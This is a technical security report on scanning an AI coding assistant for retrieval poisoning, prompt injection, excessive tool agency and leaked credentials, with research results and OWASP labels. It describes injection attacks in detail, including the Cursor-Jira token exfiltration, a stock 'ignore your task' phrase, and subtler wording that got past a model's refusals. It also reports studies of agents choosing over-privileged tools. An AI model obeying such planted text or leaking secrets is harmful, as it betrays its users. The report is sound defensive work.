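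Rerankers also help. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) added chunking and a reranker, and PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions dropped from 86–93% to 12–15%, depending on the model. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, a 2026 conference paper, also found that reranking greatly weakens earlier attacks. Nie and colleagues attribute part of the drop to chunking that split the attacker's text. Splitting isn't a reliable defense, because a 30-word passage and its question fit easily inside the largest chunks they tested, at 512 characters.

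Nie and colleagues then designed an attack on this kind of system, using passages that make sense on their own and directly answer the question. It succeeded 92–96% of the time on Natural Questions, and still 65–86% of the time across three datasets when they added published defences. They give the attacker open models similar to the victim's retriever and reranker, which is a fairly strong assumption for an outsider.

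Planted instructions face similar obstacles. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) added seven kinds of attack to product descriptions to make a shopping assistant recommend the products. About a fifth of the altered descriptions no longer reached the reranker, because the added text made them less relevant to the query. Descriptions with a stock "ignore your task" instruction failed most often at this step, about 41% of the time. Attacks built from optimised strings of characters succeeded end to end less than 2% of the time. But descriptions with instructions refined by another model usually reached the reranker, which often moved them up the list.

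Unlike most of these attackers, the employee in finding C can read the index, ask the assistant questions and adjust a page until the attack works. An internal index may also have only one or two pages that give the address of the package server, so few correct passages would compete with a false one. The high success rates from 2024 may therefore be a better guide to C than the low rates from large public stores with a reranker.

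### Why filters look better than they are

Some defences remove suspicious retrieved passages before the model sees them. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, suspected that these filters were recognising the question that PoisonedRAG copies into its planted texts. They rebuilt one such filter, RAGuard, and found that it missed 19% of the original planted texts. When they deleted only the copied question, it missed 76%, and the retriever still returned 93% of the shortened texts. OxideShield sells a filter, RAG Poison Guard, that appears to use the same method, so buyers should ask for test results without the copied question.

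False alarms receive even less attention. Of the 21 published evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym reviewed, 12 gave no false-alarm rate for the setting a user would run. In their tests, RAGuard wrongly removed about 10% of clean passages. If errors are independent, a question that retrieves five clean passages would lose at least one about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵).

Dahal and Xiong (2026) found in *Prevented is Not Protected* that a detector's results can depend heavily on how many passages the attacker plants. One detector, which flags unusual retrieval scores, caught 59 of 60 successful attacks with one planted passage and none with five. The planted passages probably stood out only while they were a minority.

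Scoring can also mislead. Researchers often count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the reply. By that count, a defence called TrustRAG prevented 20 false answers on HotpotQA and introduced 20 new ones, for no net benefit. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers and confirmed 16 of the preventions but only 6 of the new failures. In the other 14 apparent failures, the model had mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it.

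### What a scanner can establish about C

A configuration check gives the strongest evidence because it can show who may write to the index. It must cover more than the index's own permissions. If a program copies the company wiki into the index every night, the index may list that program as its only writer, while every wiki editor can in effect write to it. SecureLayer7, a security testing company, lists every route into a store, such as shared wikis, support tickets and code comments, and asks which ones an attacker could reach. For C, the same exercise might show that people outside the company can also add text.

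A content check scans stored documents for signs of an attack. LatticeFlow AI's checker scores a clean billing article 1.0 and scores the same article 0.0 when it contains a bracketed instruction to offer customers a 50% discount and keep quiet about it. Yin and colleagues trained a small detector on examples of such attacks and reached 97.3% on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. Ready-made detectors did not work across all of their attacks.

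These checks look for instructions, so they would miss a false package-server address. The company could instead compare every server address in the index with a list of approved hosts. The same method works for version numbers and other facts that a program can verify, but not for bad advice in ordinary prose.

Source-code scanning seldom finds C because the code is the same whether or not the index is poisoned, and however many people can edit it. Edit permissions are usually set in the database or the wiki. A code scanner may find an open permission if the company keeps its server settings in files alongside the code. It can also use taint analysis to follow retrieved text to a shell call, but that result would resemble finding A and wouldn't show who can write to the index.

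### Planting a marked document

A dynamic test of C adds a harmless document with a unique marker to the index, asks a related question and checks whether the marker appears in the answer. raginject, a small open-source tool, automates this test and then deletes the document. Its documentation compares it with four larger tools as of October 2026. Because raginject's developer wrote the comparison, the gaps it lists in other tools should be verified.

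| Tool | What it does with the planted text | Checks whether the system retrieved it | Name for the test or problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| raginject | Writes it to the real index and removes it | Yes | Indirect prompt injection (LLM01) |
| Promptfoo | Creates altered documents for the user to load | Not built in | RAG poisoning |
| garak | Sends it to the model in a single prompt | Not built in | Latent injection |
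| PyRIT | Tests injection through documents, without planting them in the store | Not built in | XPIA (cross-domain prompt injection attack) |
| Giskard | Tests for prompt injection in a general scan | Not built in | Prompt injection |

Another open-source scanner, VexRAG, runs PoisonedRAG and a related attack against a real index, and its scans change the index, according to its documentation. A company should run any of these tools on a test copy. If raginject crashes halfway, for example, the documents it added can stay in the index and mislead real users.

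raginject reports the two conditions separately. In a sample report, the system retrieved 19 of 52 planted documents and the model obeyed 11 of those 19. The main score leaves out the documents that the system never retrieved, so it would be 8 out of 19, or 42% blocked, although only 21% of all attempts succeeded. An optional setting puts the test question at the start of the planted document, as PoisonedRAG does. On a store of 3,914 pages, that got the document into the top four results in 12 out of 12 trials, compared with about half the time without it. The setting suits a test of the model's behaviour, but it assumes an attacker who knows how the question will be worded.

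The built-in documents all contain instructions, so a good score wouldn't show that the assistant resists false facts. In raginject's own benchmark, a defensive system prompt raised the share of blocked instructions for all five models, in one case from 31% to 85%. But when Dahal and Xiong told a model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, its acceptance of planted falsehoods on HotpotQA rose from 35% to 61%. Although the two tests used different models and wording, a prompt that works against instructions can't be assumed to work against falsehoods.

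For C, the team should write its own test. It could plant a page stating that the package server is at `marker-7f3.invalid`, an address that can never work because the ending `.invalid` is reserved, and then ask the assistant how to install an internal package. Promptfoo's *RAG Poisoning* supports tests like this by letting the user list the false statements to look for. However, its command for generating documents sends the full text of the originals to a remote service, which may rule it out for internal documentation.

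The team should also watch which commands the assistant runs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that retrieve documents, warns that planted instructions can alter an agent's plan or lead it to call unintended tools. The assistant fails the test if it tries to install from the false address, even if its written answer never mentions that address.

If the marker appears, the team knows that a planted page can change this answer with this model. It doesn't know whether somebody has already planted a real one. To confirm that any employee could do it, the tester has to add the page from an ordinary employee's account, because an administrator's account would bypass the permission that C is about.

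### Three labels and three repairs

OWASP's lists offer three plausible labels for C, besides the prompt injection label that several test tools use.

| Label | Where it directs the developer | Likely repair | What it may leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05:2026) | The stored documents and who can change them | Limit write access, review edits and keep old versions | A mistake or attack by an approved editor |
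| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM09:2026) | The search index | Separate users' data, add a reranker or change how the search works | Any employee can still add a false page |
| Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) | What the agent reads, remembers and does with it | Clear tainted memories and require approval before acting on retrieved text | A false answer that a developer follows by hand |

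The second label has the advantage of naming the component. According to IronCore Labs, OWASP added that entry in response to requests for guidance on securing RAG. But Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* lists exposure of sensitive data first among the entry's risks. A developer who relies on that description may restrict who can read the index, when C is about who can write to it.

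Changes to the search can still help. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested an attack that works only if its planted texts are retrieved together. Combining vector search with keyword search cut the rate of joint retrieval from 38% to zero. The same change might do little against PoisonedRAG, since a keyword search would also favour a page that repeats the question.

Data and Model Poisoning is the best main label for C because it leads to the repair that removes the weakness, which is to let only approved people publish to the index and have somebody review each change. The label suggests that poisoning has already happened, so the scanner should describe the finding accurately, as in "Any employee can change documents that the assistant relies on." Memory and Context Poisoning should be a related label, because the assistant is an agent and may act on what it reads. If the assistant saves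 notes between sessions, deleting a false page from the index won't delete a note that repeats it.

The company can also avoid retrieval for a fact as important as the package server's address. It can put the address in the assistant's fixed settings and block installation from anywhere else. A false page could then still mislead a reader, but it couldn't cause packages to be installed from another server.

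## Finding excessive agency: mcp-sec-audit and ACaM

Finding D, the coding assistant's shell tool, involves no planted text or coding error. To report it as excessive agency, a scanner has to work out what the assistant can do and compare that with what it is for. Two research programs from 2026, mcp-sec-audit and ACaM, list capabilities in different ways, but neither can make this comparison because neither takes a description of the task as input.

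### Functions, permissions and autonomy

Excessive agency rose from sixth to third in OWASP's 2026 ranking. OWASP traces it to three causes, which one of its examples clearly distinguishes. In that example, a personal assistant summarises a user's incoming email, and an attacker sends a message that gets the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it.

| Cause | In the email assistant | Repair |
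|---|---|---|
| Excessive functionality | The plugin can send email as well as read it | Use a plugin that only reads |
| Excessive permissions | The plugin's login to the mail service allows more than reading | Log in with read-only access |
| Excessive autonomy | The assistant sends email without asking | Have the user review and send each draft |

Any of these fixes could stop the attack, although the last depends on the user reading the drafts carefully. Limiting how many emails the assistant can send would only reduce the damage.

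A scanner has to look in a different place for each cause. Functions appear in the list of tools and in the tools' code. Permissions usually belong to the account a tool logs in with, so the evidence is in the settings of the mail service or database. Autonomy depends on the host, and MCP doesn't require the host to ask for approval. A scan of an MCP server's code therefore can't show whether anyone will approve what the server does.

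Developers often give agents unneeded functions for convenience. A team might try a plugin during development, switch to a better one and leave the old one available to the agent. A developer whose application has to write a file might give the model a shell tool, which can also run any other command. OWASP recommends a narrow file-writing tool instead.

### Why a list of capabilities is not enough

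*SkillScope* (2026), a study of agent skills, starts from Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that a program should run with the fewest privileges its job requires. If *C* is the set of things an agent can do and *N* is the set its task needs, the excess is *C* \ *N*, everything in *C* that is not in *N*. A scanner can estimate *C* from the code, but *N* depends on what people want the agent for. An agent that administers servers may well need a shell tool while one that summarises tickets doesn't, even though the tool's code could be identical in both.

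SkillScope ties *N* to the user's current request, so the same skill can be over-privileged in one session but not in another. This is stricter than a fixed list for each agent, but a scanner that runs before deployment can't apply it because users haven't made their requests yet.

### mcp-sec-audit: keywords, weights and a sandbox

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, an open-source program that checks an MCP server before a company deploys it. Its rulebook sorts capabilities into families, such as command execution, file reading, file writing and outbound network access. Each family has a severity weight and a set of indicators, which are keywords or text patterns such as `subprocess.run` for command execution. The static scan searches Python code and tool descriptions for these indicators and assigns a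 confidence to each capability it finds.

The risk score is a weighted sum of those confidences, and the scanner converts it to low, medium, high or critical. The score therefore mixes confidence in a finding with the severity of the problem. If command execution had an illustrative weight of 50 and file reading a weight of 25, command execution detected with a confidence of 0.5 would add 25 to the score, the same as file reading detected with a confidence of 1.0, though a developer would want to handle the two differently.

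An optional second scan runs the server in a container. A test program calls the server's tools with hostile values, such as fragments of shell commands and file paths outside the permitted folder. Meanwhile, a monitor records commands, file access and network connections using eBPF, a Linux feature for observing programs' requests to the operating system. The scanner infers capabilities from this record. The setup requires Linux, a container with elevated privileges and some manual preparation.

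Huang and colleagues tested the scanner on MCPTox, a benchmark of tool poisoning with 491 samples based on 45 real servers. They report a detection rate of 74.7% overall (367 samples) and 100% for samples with explicit capability indicators. The overall rate is more informative, because a scanner that searches for these indicators should find the samples that contain them. The scanner rated 92.3% of the samples low and the rest medium, although all of them were attacks. The low ratings make some sense because a poisoned description can do its harm through other tools, but they also mean that a low score is no reason to trust the tool in finding B.

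They also ran both scans on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The static scan flagged both Python servers but none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it can't yet analyse. The sandbox scan flagged all nine. However, five of the JavaScript servers got exactly the same score, 60.7, even though their flaws ranged from hidden instructions to outdated packages. The score probably reflects something all five do when they run, such as loading files or opening a connection, rather than their flaws. Huang and colleagues tested no harmless servers, so they can't rule this out or give a false-alarm rate. In their summary, they also report that the sandbox raised scores by 36.2 points on average, but the nine increases they list average 52.2.

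The paper suggests configuring automated pipelines to fail the build when the static scan returns "critical". That rule would have passed every sample in the paper's own static scans. Its test tool, which executes commands, handles files and uses the network, scored 42.5 out of 100, and the highest score on MCPTox was 49.05. Both scores are rated medium.

### ACaM: a graph of the whole agent

Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *ACaM*, analyse an agent's complete Python source code instead of one server at a time. Their example has two tools. One, `get_news`, reads an access token, stores it in a dictionary that the tools share and fetches headlines. The other, `sync_prefs`, sends the whole dictionary to a server that stores the user's preferences. Each tool looks reasonable, but together they send the news token to a server that has no use for it. ACaM finds the leak in six steps:

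1. It draws a graph of the agent's components (the tools, the control loop and the model) and the channels between them, such as files, network calls and shared variables.
2. It labels each channel public, internal or secret. A language model can suggest a higher label but can't lower one.
3. It traces data through the code. Since `get_news` writes a secret into the dictionary, the dictionary's label rises to secret. ACaM traces untrusted text separately, because text from the web is public and would otherwise lose its origin when the code mixed it with secret data.
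4. It fills in 19 core properties for each component, such as whether it reads secrets, writes files or starts other programs. The code settles most of them. The model supplies judgements that the code's structure can't, such as whether a check on a user's role controls access.
5. It records an answer that depends on another component as a condition, such as "`sync_prefs` leaks a secret if `get_news` writes one into the dictionary". It then resolves these conditions in rounds until nothing changes.
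6. It searches the finished graph for dangerous patterns, such as a route from a secret to an outside address.

The model also proposes extra properties for each agent, to cover patterns that the fixed 19 miss.

Santra and colleagues collected 43 agents from GitHub, with about six tools each. They annotated ten by hand, plus 14 variants in which they had planted hidden leaks. ACaM's properties matched the annotations with an F1 of 0.983. Without the language model it reached 0.934, and the best use of a language model alone reached 0.814. The 14 variants also tested whether a method could reconstruct the planted leak. ACaM scored 0.980 out of 1 and Semgrep 0.265. The better of two language models scored 0.903, even counting only its best prompt for each agent. Language models usually named the secret and the exit correctly but failed to give the full route 40% of the time, compared with 7%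 for ACaM. These results are good, but the test was narrow because the researchers planted the leaks themselves and all the variants came from the same ten agents.

On the 43 unmodified agents, ACaM reported 1,920 distinct paths, of which 1,692 were routes for indirect prompt injection. It rated 123 paths critical, 107 for code execution and 16 for exposed credentials. Santra and colleagues checked all 123 by hand and confirmed that each exists in the code. They used a language model to check the rest, and it accepted more than 98% of the candidates rated high or medium that it was given.

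They also built working attacks for ten findings in nine agents. Six of these attacks ran code of the attacker's choice, though three of the six assume that the attacker can already write files on the same machine. All ten worked with a small Qwen model that has little safety training. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked the blunt attempts, but all ten succeeded once the researchers worded them more subtly. They didn't test a stronger model. Two of the attacks run when the agent loads a tampered file at startup, before any model is involved, so a better model wouldn't prevent them.

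A scan costs about $0.77 and takes about a minute, which is affordable for each release and perhaps for each code change.

### Code, descriptions and behaviour

| Evidence | mcp-sec-audit | ACaM |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Searches Python for text patterns | Traces data across all of an agent's Python code |
| Descriptions | Searches them for the same kinds of indicator | Doesn't accept them as evidence |
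| Behaviour | Records what one server does in a sandbox | Doesn't run the agent |

ACaM ignores tool descriptions, with good reason. Santra and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which an MCP tool's description did not match its code in 10% to 13% of cases. They call the dangerous mismatches capability laundering, such as when a weather tool also reads a credentials file and sends it elsewhere. A scanner that relies on descriptions would pass that tool if its description mentioned only the weather.

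ACaM needs the code, though, so it can't analyse a server that runs on somebody else's machines, such as the one in finding B. It also can't determine which file a program will open if the program assembles the path while running, and it treats the contents of such a file as not secret. A sandbox run would show which file the program opened, but only for the inputs that the tester tried.

*My Credentials, Please* (2026) uses both static analysis and test runs to find tools that access files beyond what their descriptions cover. Its static analysis flagged 2,818 of 4,292 MCP servers, about two-thirds. It then runs individual tools to confirm that they open such files. This step is essential because the static analysis flags too many servers to set priorities.

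### What the two scanners would report about finding D

If the company ran mcp-sec-audit on the assistant's source code, the scanner would match `subprocess.run` and report command execution. It would recommend container settings such as `no-new-privileges`, which stops a process from gaining further rights. These settings are sensible for almost any deployment, but the shell could still read a token that the assistant can read. The scanner wouldn't recommend removing the shell tool, because its advice depends only on the capability it detects.

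ACaM would mark the shell tool as a component that starts other programs, if the assistant uses an agent framework that ACaM recognises. It would probably also report the route from a ticket through the model to the shell, which is finding A. That would be more useful, because it shows what an attacker could do with the tool. But once outside text reaches the model, ACaM treats every tool the model can call as exposed, and it never lowers a label because of a sanitiser. If the company added a short list of permitted commands, ACaM's graph would still contain the route, and somebody would have to dismiss it.

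Neither result states that the assistant could do its job without a shell. A person who knows the job would have to add that.

The shell tool could also cause trouble without an attacker. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested 11 models and found that most used more powerful tools even when weaker ones were enough, and did so more often after a failed attempt. An assistant whose documentation search fails may therefore turn to the shell. *FORTIS* (2026) found similar behaviour with ordinary requests. For example, models chose a broader tool because a narrow one lacked an optional feature. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that agents made fewer such choices when labels showed them each tool's level of privilege, but it recommends labels only alongside external enforcement. The company can enforce the limit completely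 by removing the tool.

### Harmless tools, harmful combinations

The most important combination is private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, which Snyk reports under the code TF001. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent with all three.

An assistant that closely resembles the company's was attacked in August 2025. Snyk's *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) describes how Marina Simakov of Zenity attacked Cursor through Jira, an issue tracker. In a realistic version of the attack, the attacker emails a company's support address, and the email becomes a ticket. A developer then asks Cursor to work on the ticket. An instruction hidden in the ticket tells Cursor to find "apples", defined as long strings that begin with the same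 characters as many login tokens. Cursor finds them in local files and sends them out in a web request. Telling Cursor never to look for secrets would help little, because the ticket doesn't mention secrets.

Each tool in this attack was doing its normal job. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) explains that ordinary permissions don't prevent such attacks because permission to read data doesn't control where the program then sends it. In its demonstration, an agent was allowed to read its conversation history and send Slack messages, and an instruction in a GitHub issue caused it to use these two permissions to leak data. The steps can also use tools from different suppliers. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers and found that 8.7% of the tools, on 27.2% of the servers, could be used in such an attack.

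A scanner that scores each tool alone can't represent this risk, because the attack needs one tool for each role. Suppose the scanner gives a ticket reader 10 points, a file reader 20 and a web request tool 15, all of which are low scores. Adding them up doesn't solve the problem, because three web request tools would also total 45 points, even though none of them can read a file to leak.

Counting complete combinations is more useful. If an agent has three tools that read outside text, two that read private data and two that can send data out, it has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. Removing one of the sending tools leaves six, and removing both leaves none. Snyk's *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes a scanner that applies this idea. The scanner builds a graph of the orders in which an agent might call its tools, and records how trustworthy and how sensitive each tool's data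 is. Unlike ACaM, it analyzes types of tool and doesn't trace a particular secret through the code.

Repairing D by removing the shell tool would stop a hostile ticket from running commands. But the assistant would still read tickets, fetch private code and send values to the third party's MCP server, which are the three capabilities Willison warns about. A single tool or server can also have all three. Through GitHub's MCP server, an attacker could file a public issue that made an agent read a private repository and publish its contents in a pull request. Removing the shell tool is worthwhile, but the company should rescan the assistant afterwards and not assume that it can no longer leak data.

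### Do capability scanners flag every useful agent?

An agent that can't read anything private, take in outside text or affect anything is safe but rarely useful, so a scanner that reports these capabilities will report most agents that people want. For example, Huang and colleagues show their scanner rating file reading as high risk on a server built to read local financial reports. ACaM's 1,920 paths average about 45 per agent. AppSec Santa, a small independent website, ran a pattern scanner on 33 MCP servers and judged only 6 of its 27 detections to be genuine concerns. Most of the others were standard instructions or functions that the developers had intended. This is one site's judgement of a small sample, but it fits the other results.

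The usual answer is to have someone declare the agent's task, so that the scanner can report only what goes beyond it. Phone software provides a precedent. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) notes that Android apps request permissions from a fixed list, which let a scanner called Stowaway measure how often apps requested more than they needed. Agent skills have no such list, but at least four proposals in the skills standard's repository would add fields for developers to declare things like required permissions and access to credentials.

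The company doesn't have to wait for a standard. It could write a short declaration for its own assistant and compare it with the capabilities that a scanner finds:

| Capability found | What the declaration allows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read issue tickets | Yes | No finding |
| Search the documentation | Yes | No finding |
| Run any shell command | No | Excessive functionality (finding D) |
| Read every repository | Only the repository for the current ticket | Excessive permissions (part of finding E) |
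| Submit a code change | Yes, after a developer's review | Excessive autonomy if the code can skip the review |

The declaration prevents most needless alarms, since a tool for reading tickets is no longer flagged merely for reading them, but it doesn't make the permitted capabilities safe. *SkillGuard* (2026), a system that enforces declared permissions for skills, missed an attack in which an email skill forwarded the whole inbox to a stranger, because the declaration allowed the skill to send email. It also missed an attack that changed politically sensitive words in a document, because the skill was allowed to edit documents. *SkillGuard* suggests finer limits, such as a list of permitted web domains. These would help with the email attack but not with the document attack, where the harm is in the edited text. A company therefore still needs to check combinations of the capabilities it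 has approved.

It also matters who writes the declaration. Santra and colleagues propose generating an agent's minimal permissions automatically from the capabilities that ACaM finds in its code. This would save work and prevent the agent from gaining new powers unnoticed, but it can't reveal excessive capabilities the agent already has. The assistant's code runs shell commands, so the generated policy would allow them, and D would disappear from the report even though the tool remained. The people responsible for the assistant's work should write the declaration before they see the scanner's list.

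They may disagree about the task. The build pipeline already tests each code change, so the assistant doesn't need a shell for that, but some developers may want the assistant to reproduce bugs too. If the company agrees, it should add "run the project's tests" to the declaration rather than "run shell commands". A narrow tool could then run the tests in a container with no network access and no repository token. A scanner would still be right to report the general shell tool.

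## Classifying credential findings: the OWASP Non-Human Identities Top 10

Finding E is partly about excessive permissions, because the assistant's token gives access to every repository. The token also never expires. Suppose a scanner now finds a copy of it in a configuration file that every developer can read. A third OWASP list, the Non-Human Identities (NHI) Top 10, covers all three faults.

### Ten risks for machine credentials

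The list was available by January 2025, when The Hacker News' *OWASP NHI Top 10* (2025) explained it. OWASP says the list is meant to help organisations secure the non-human identities in their environment, and doesn't mention AI. Most entries would apply equally to software without AI, such as a nightly backup program. The entry titles used here are the English ones kept in Takeyama's unofficial Japanese translation, *OWASP Non-Human Identities Top 10 ja*.

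| Label | Risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| NHI1:2025 | Improper Offboarding | An identity stays active after its purpose or its owner has gone |
| NHI2:2025 | Secret Leakage | A key or token ends up in code, a settings file or a log |
| NHI3:2025 | Vulnerable Third-Party NHI | An attacker compromises an outside product that has access to the company's systems |
| NHI4:2025 | Insecure Authentication | Software proves its identity by a weak or outdated method |
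| NHI5:2025 | Overprivileged NHI | An identity has more permissions than its work needs |
| NHI6:2025 | Insecure Cloud Deployment Configurations | A badly configured build pipeline gives an attacker a way into the cloud |
| NHI7:2025 | Long-Lived Secrets | A key or token stays valid far longer than necessary |
| NHI8:2025 | Environment Isolation | Test and production systems share an identity |
| NHI9:2025 | NHI Reuse | Several applications share an identity, so one break-in affects them all |
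| NHI10:2025 | Human Use of NHI | A person works through a machine's account, which hides who did what |

OWASP appears not to have published a second edition. Aembit's *OWASP’s Top Security Risks for Non-Human Identities and How to Address Them*, a vendor's guide that quotes figures from early 2026, still describes the first. OWASP has edited the text, though. In April 2025 it divided improper offboarding into three situations, in a change recorded on GitHub as *Expand Improper Offboarding to cover Stale scenarios* (2025). An identity is stale if nothing uses it any longer, and orphaned if its owner has left and nobody has taken over. In the third situation, an employee who has seen a credential but never owned it leaves, and nobody revokes the credential.

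That third situation could apply to E. Any developer who read the configuration file and has since left the company may still have a working token. A scanner can't detect this from the file alone, because the file doesn't record who had access to it or who has left.

### Four criteria and their assumptions

OWASP's contributors ranked the risks by scoring each from 1 to 3 on four criteria. *ランキング基準* ("Ranking criteria"), part of the same Japanese translation, gives the details.

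| Criterion | 1 | 2 | 3 | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | Hard | Average | Easy | The organisation already has the weakness, and the attacker knows enough to use it |
| Prevalence | Uncommon | Common | Widespread | Existing protective measures don't count |
| Detectability | Easy | Average | Hard | The organisation has normal means of detection |
| Technical impact | Low | Moderate | Severe | The worst case happens |

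A high detectability score means that defenders have trouble finding the problem. OWASP deliberately left out the likelihood of particular attacks and the circumstances of particular organisations.

Skverer (2025) writes in *Introducing the OWASP NHI Top 10* that the contributors came from Astrix Security, Palo Alto, Torch Security, Snyk and Orca. They reviewed data on real breaches, read industry reports and drew on their own experience. These security companies see many breaches, but they also have a commercial interest in how seriously customers take the subject. Skverer describes no vote or count that would let an outsider reproduce the ranking.

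The ranking page has no formula for combining the four scores. It is based on OWASP's general Risk Rating Methodology, which multiplies likelihood by impact. If the first three scores together represent likelihood, a simple version would be:

risk = (exploitability + prevalence + detectability) ÷ 3 × impact

OWASP rates improper offboarding as easy to exploit, widespread, hard to detect and severe. It therefore gets the highest possible score, (3 + 3 + 3) ÷ 3 × 3 = 9, which fits its place at the top of the list. The other rows in this table are illustrations, not OWASP's ratings, and show how the score would change if one assumption didn't hold.

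| Case | Exploitability | Prevalence | Detectability | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's rating of improper offboarding | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| An outsider must first find a way to the credential | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| A scanner can easily find the credential | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| The credential opens only an empty test server | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The worst-case assumption has the largest effect because the formula multiplies everything else by impact. It also makes the risks hard to tell apart, since almost any credential can give access to something important in the worst case. If all ten entries scored 3 for impact, the formula would allow only seven results, the whole numbers from 3 to 9, and some entries would have to tie. A difference of one or two places on the list may therefore not reflect a difference in risk.

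The assumption about exploitability probably favours some entries over others. If an organisation "already has" secret leakage, the attacker only needs to use the exposed secret, whereas with long-lived secrets the attacker still has to get hold of a token that doesn't expire. This would help explain why OWASP put leakage second and long-lived secrets seventh. For improper offboarding, OWASP concedes that ease of exploitation "greatly depends on context", and justifies the top rating by citing an insider or an attacker already moving through the company's network.

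Once a scanner has reported E, two of the four criteria, detectability and prevalence, no longer matter to the company. The scanner has already found the problem, and how often other companies have it doesn't change what an attacker could do with this token. Exploitability and impact still matter, but the company can now replace OWASP's assumptions about them with facts, such as who can read the file and what the repositories contain.

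### Finding E under three labels

| Label | What the scanner sees | Repair | What remains if the company stops there |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHI7:2025, Long-Lived Secrets | The token has no expiry date | Rotate: issue a new token with a short life and revoke the old one | The new token opens every repository and may end up in the same file |
| NHI5:2025, Overprivileged NHI | The token covers every repository | Narrow: limit it to the repositories the assistant works on | A thief can read those repositories indefinitely |
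| NHI2:2025, Secret Leakage | The token is in a configuration file | Remove: take it out of the file and store it elsewhere | Every earlier copy of the file contains a working token |

Finding E's three labels describe separate faults that no single repair fixes, unlike finding A's labels, which described points on one path that a single repair could block. A dashboard that closes E when somebody deletes the token from the file would hide a token that is still valid. The scanner should keep the three results under one heading and close each one separately.

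It should also group them by token. Matching by location works for A but fails when the same token appears in four files. A scanner can compare hashes of the tokens it finds to recognise repeats without storing the secret. This could also show that the build pipeline uses the token, in which case the scanner would add NHI Reuse to the labels, and rotating the token could stop the pipeline.

Astrix Security's *OWASP NHI Top 10* stresses that a secret with no expiry gives a thief extended or indefinite access. Suppose someone copies the file in March and a stranger finds the copy in September. The token in it would still work, whereas a one-day token would have expired months earlier. Rotation has this benefit only if the team also revokes the old token, and teams sometimes leave it active in case something still depends on it.

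The company can make all three repairs in one change. It creates a short-lived token with narrow permissions, stores it outside the file, switches the assistant to it, revokes the old token and then deletes the old string from the file. If the repository host's logs show that a stranger has used the old token, the company should revoke that token first, even though the assistant will stop working until it has the new one.

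It is harder to decide where to store the new token. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a popular code-formatting server that reads the files it should format but also searches the folders above them for configuration files with credentials. *MCP-38* recommends storing credentials in a secret manager, a service that encrypts them and releases them on request, rather than in configuration files or environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts). This would stop the code formatter from getting the token, but it might not resolve finding A, because a shell command that runs with the assistant's privileges may be able to request the token from the secret manager too. A separate program could hold the token and fetch the code for the assistant, so that neither the model nor the shell has access to the token.

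### How often agents leak credentials

The best measurement of credential leaks so far covers agent skills. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of 17,022 skills from a February 2026 snapshot of 170,226 on the marketplace SkillsMP. They searched the text and code for signs of credentials, ran the likely candidates in a sandbox with mock credentials, and had three reviewers classify what was left. They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1%. Of these, 437 came from careless developers and 83 were malicious.

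With a sample this large, the sampling error is only about 0.3 percentage points either way. The method is more likely to have missed leaks than to have reported false ones, because the code analysis handled only Python and JavaScript and followed data only within single functions. However, the figure covers only one marketplace and doesn't show how many people had installed the 520 skills.

Only 107 of the skills had a credential written into them through negligence, like the token in E. Debugging messages were the most common problem, making up 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in the careless group. A developer adds a line that prints a key while testing and forgets to remove it. In an ordinary program the key would appear on the developer's screen or in a log, but an agent framework captures what a skill prints and gives it to the model. Anyone who can question the agent may then be able to get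 the key by asking for it.

This matters for E because the company could store its token securely and still leak it. If the code that fetches a repository prints its request for debugging, including the token, the token becomes part of the text the model reads. An attacker could then ask for it in a ticket, without using the shell. The label would again be Secret Leakage, but the fix would be to delete the print statement and rotate the token. A scanner that searches files for strings resembling tokens would report nothing. Chen and colleagues found that 76.3% of cases required reading a skill's description and its code together.

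They report that 466 of the 520 affected skills were exploitable in the sandbox. Because the sandbox used mock credentials, this shows that the secrets could be reached, not that each developer's real key was still valid. They also found signs of AI-assisted development in 72% of the hard-coded cases and conclude that code generators spread insecure habits. This may be true, but to show it they would also need to measure how many unaffected skills have those signs. If that figure is also 72%, AI-assisted skills are no more likely than others to contain hard-coded credentials.

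After the researchers reported the problems, developers fixed 91.6% of the hard-coded cases. But secrets developers had removed from the original repositories survived in more than 50 forks, which are copies under other people's accounts. The original developer can't edit those copies, so has to revoke the credential.

There is less evidence for MCP configurations. Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six registries in 2025 and found that one registry, mcp.so, displays sample configurations that can expose the server owner's own tokens. An attacker with an owner's GitHub token can rewrite the tool descriptions of a legitimate server, so a credential leaked at one company can lead to a poisoned tool like B at another.

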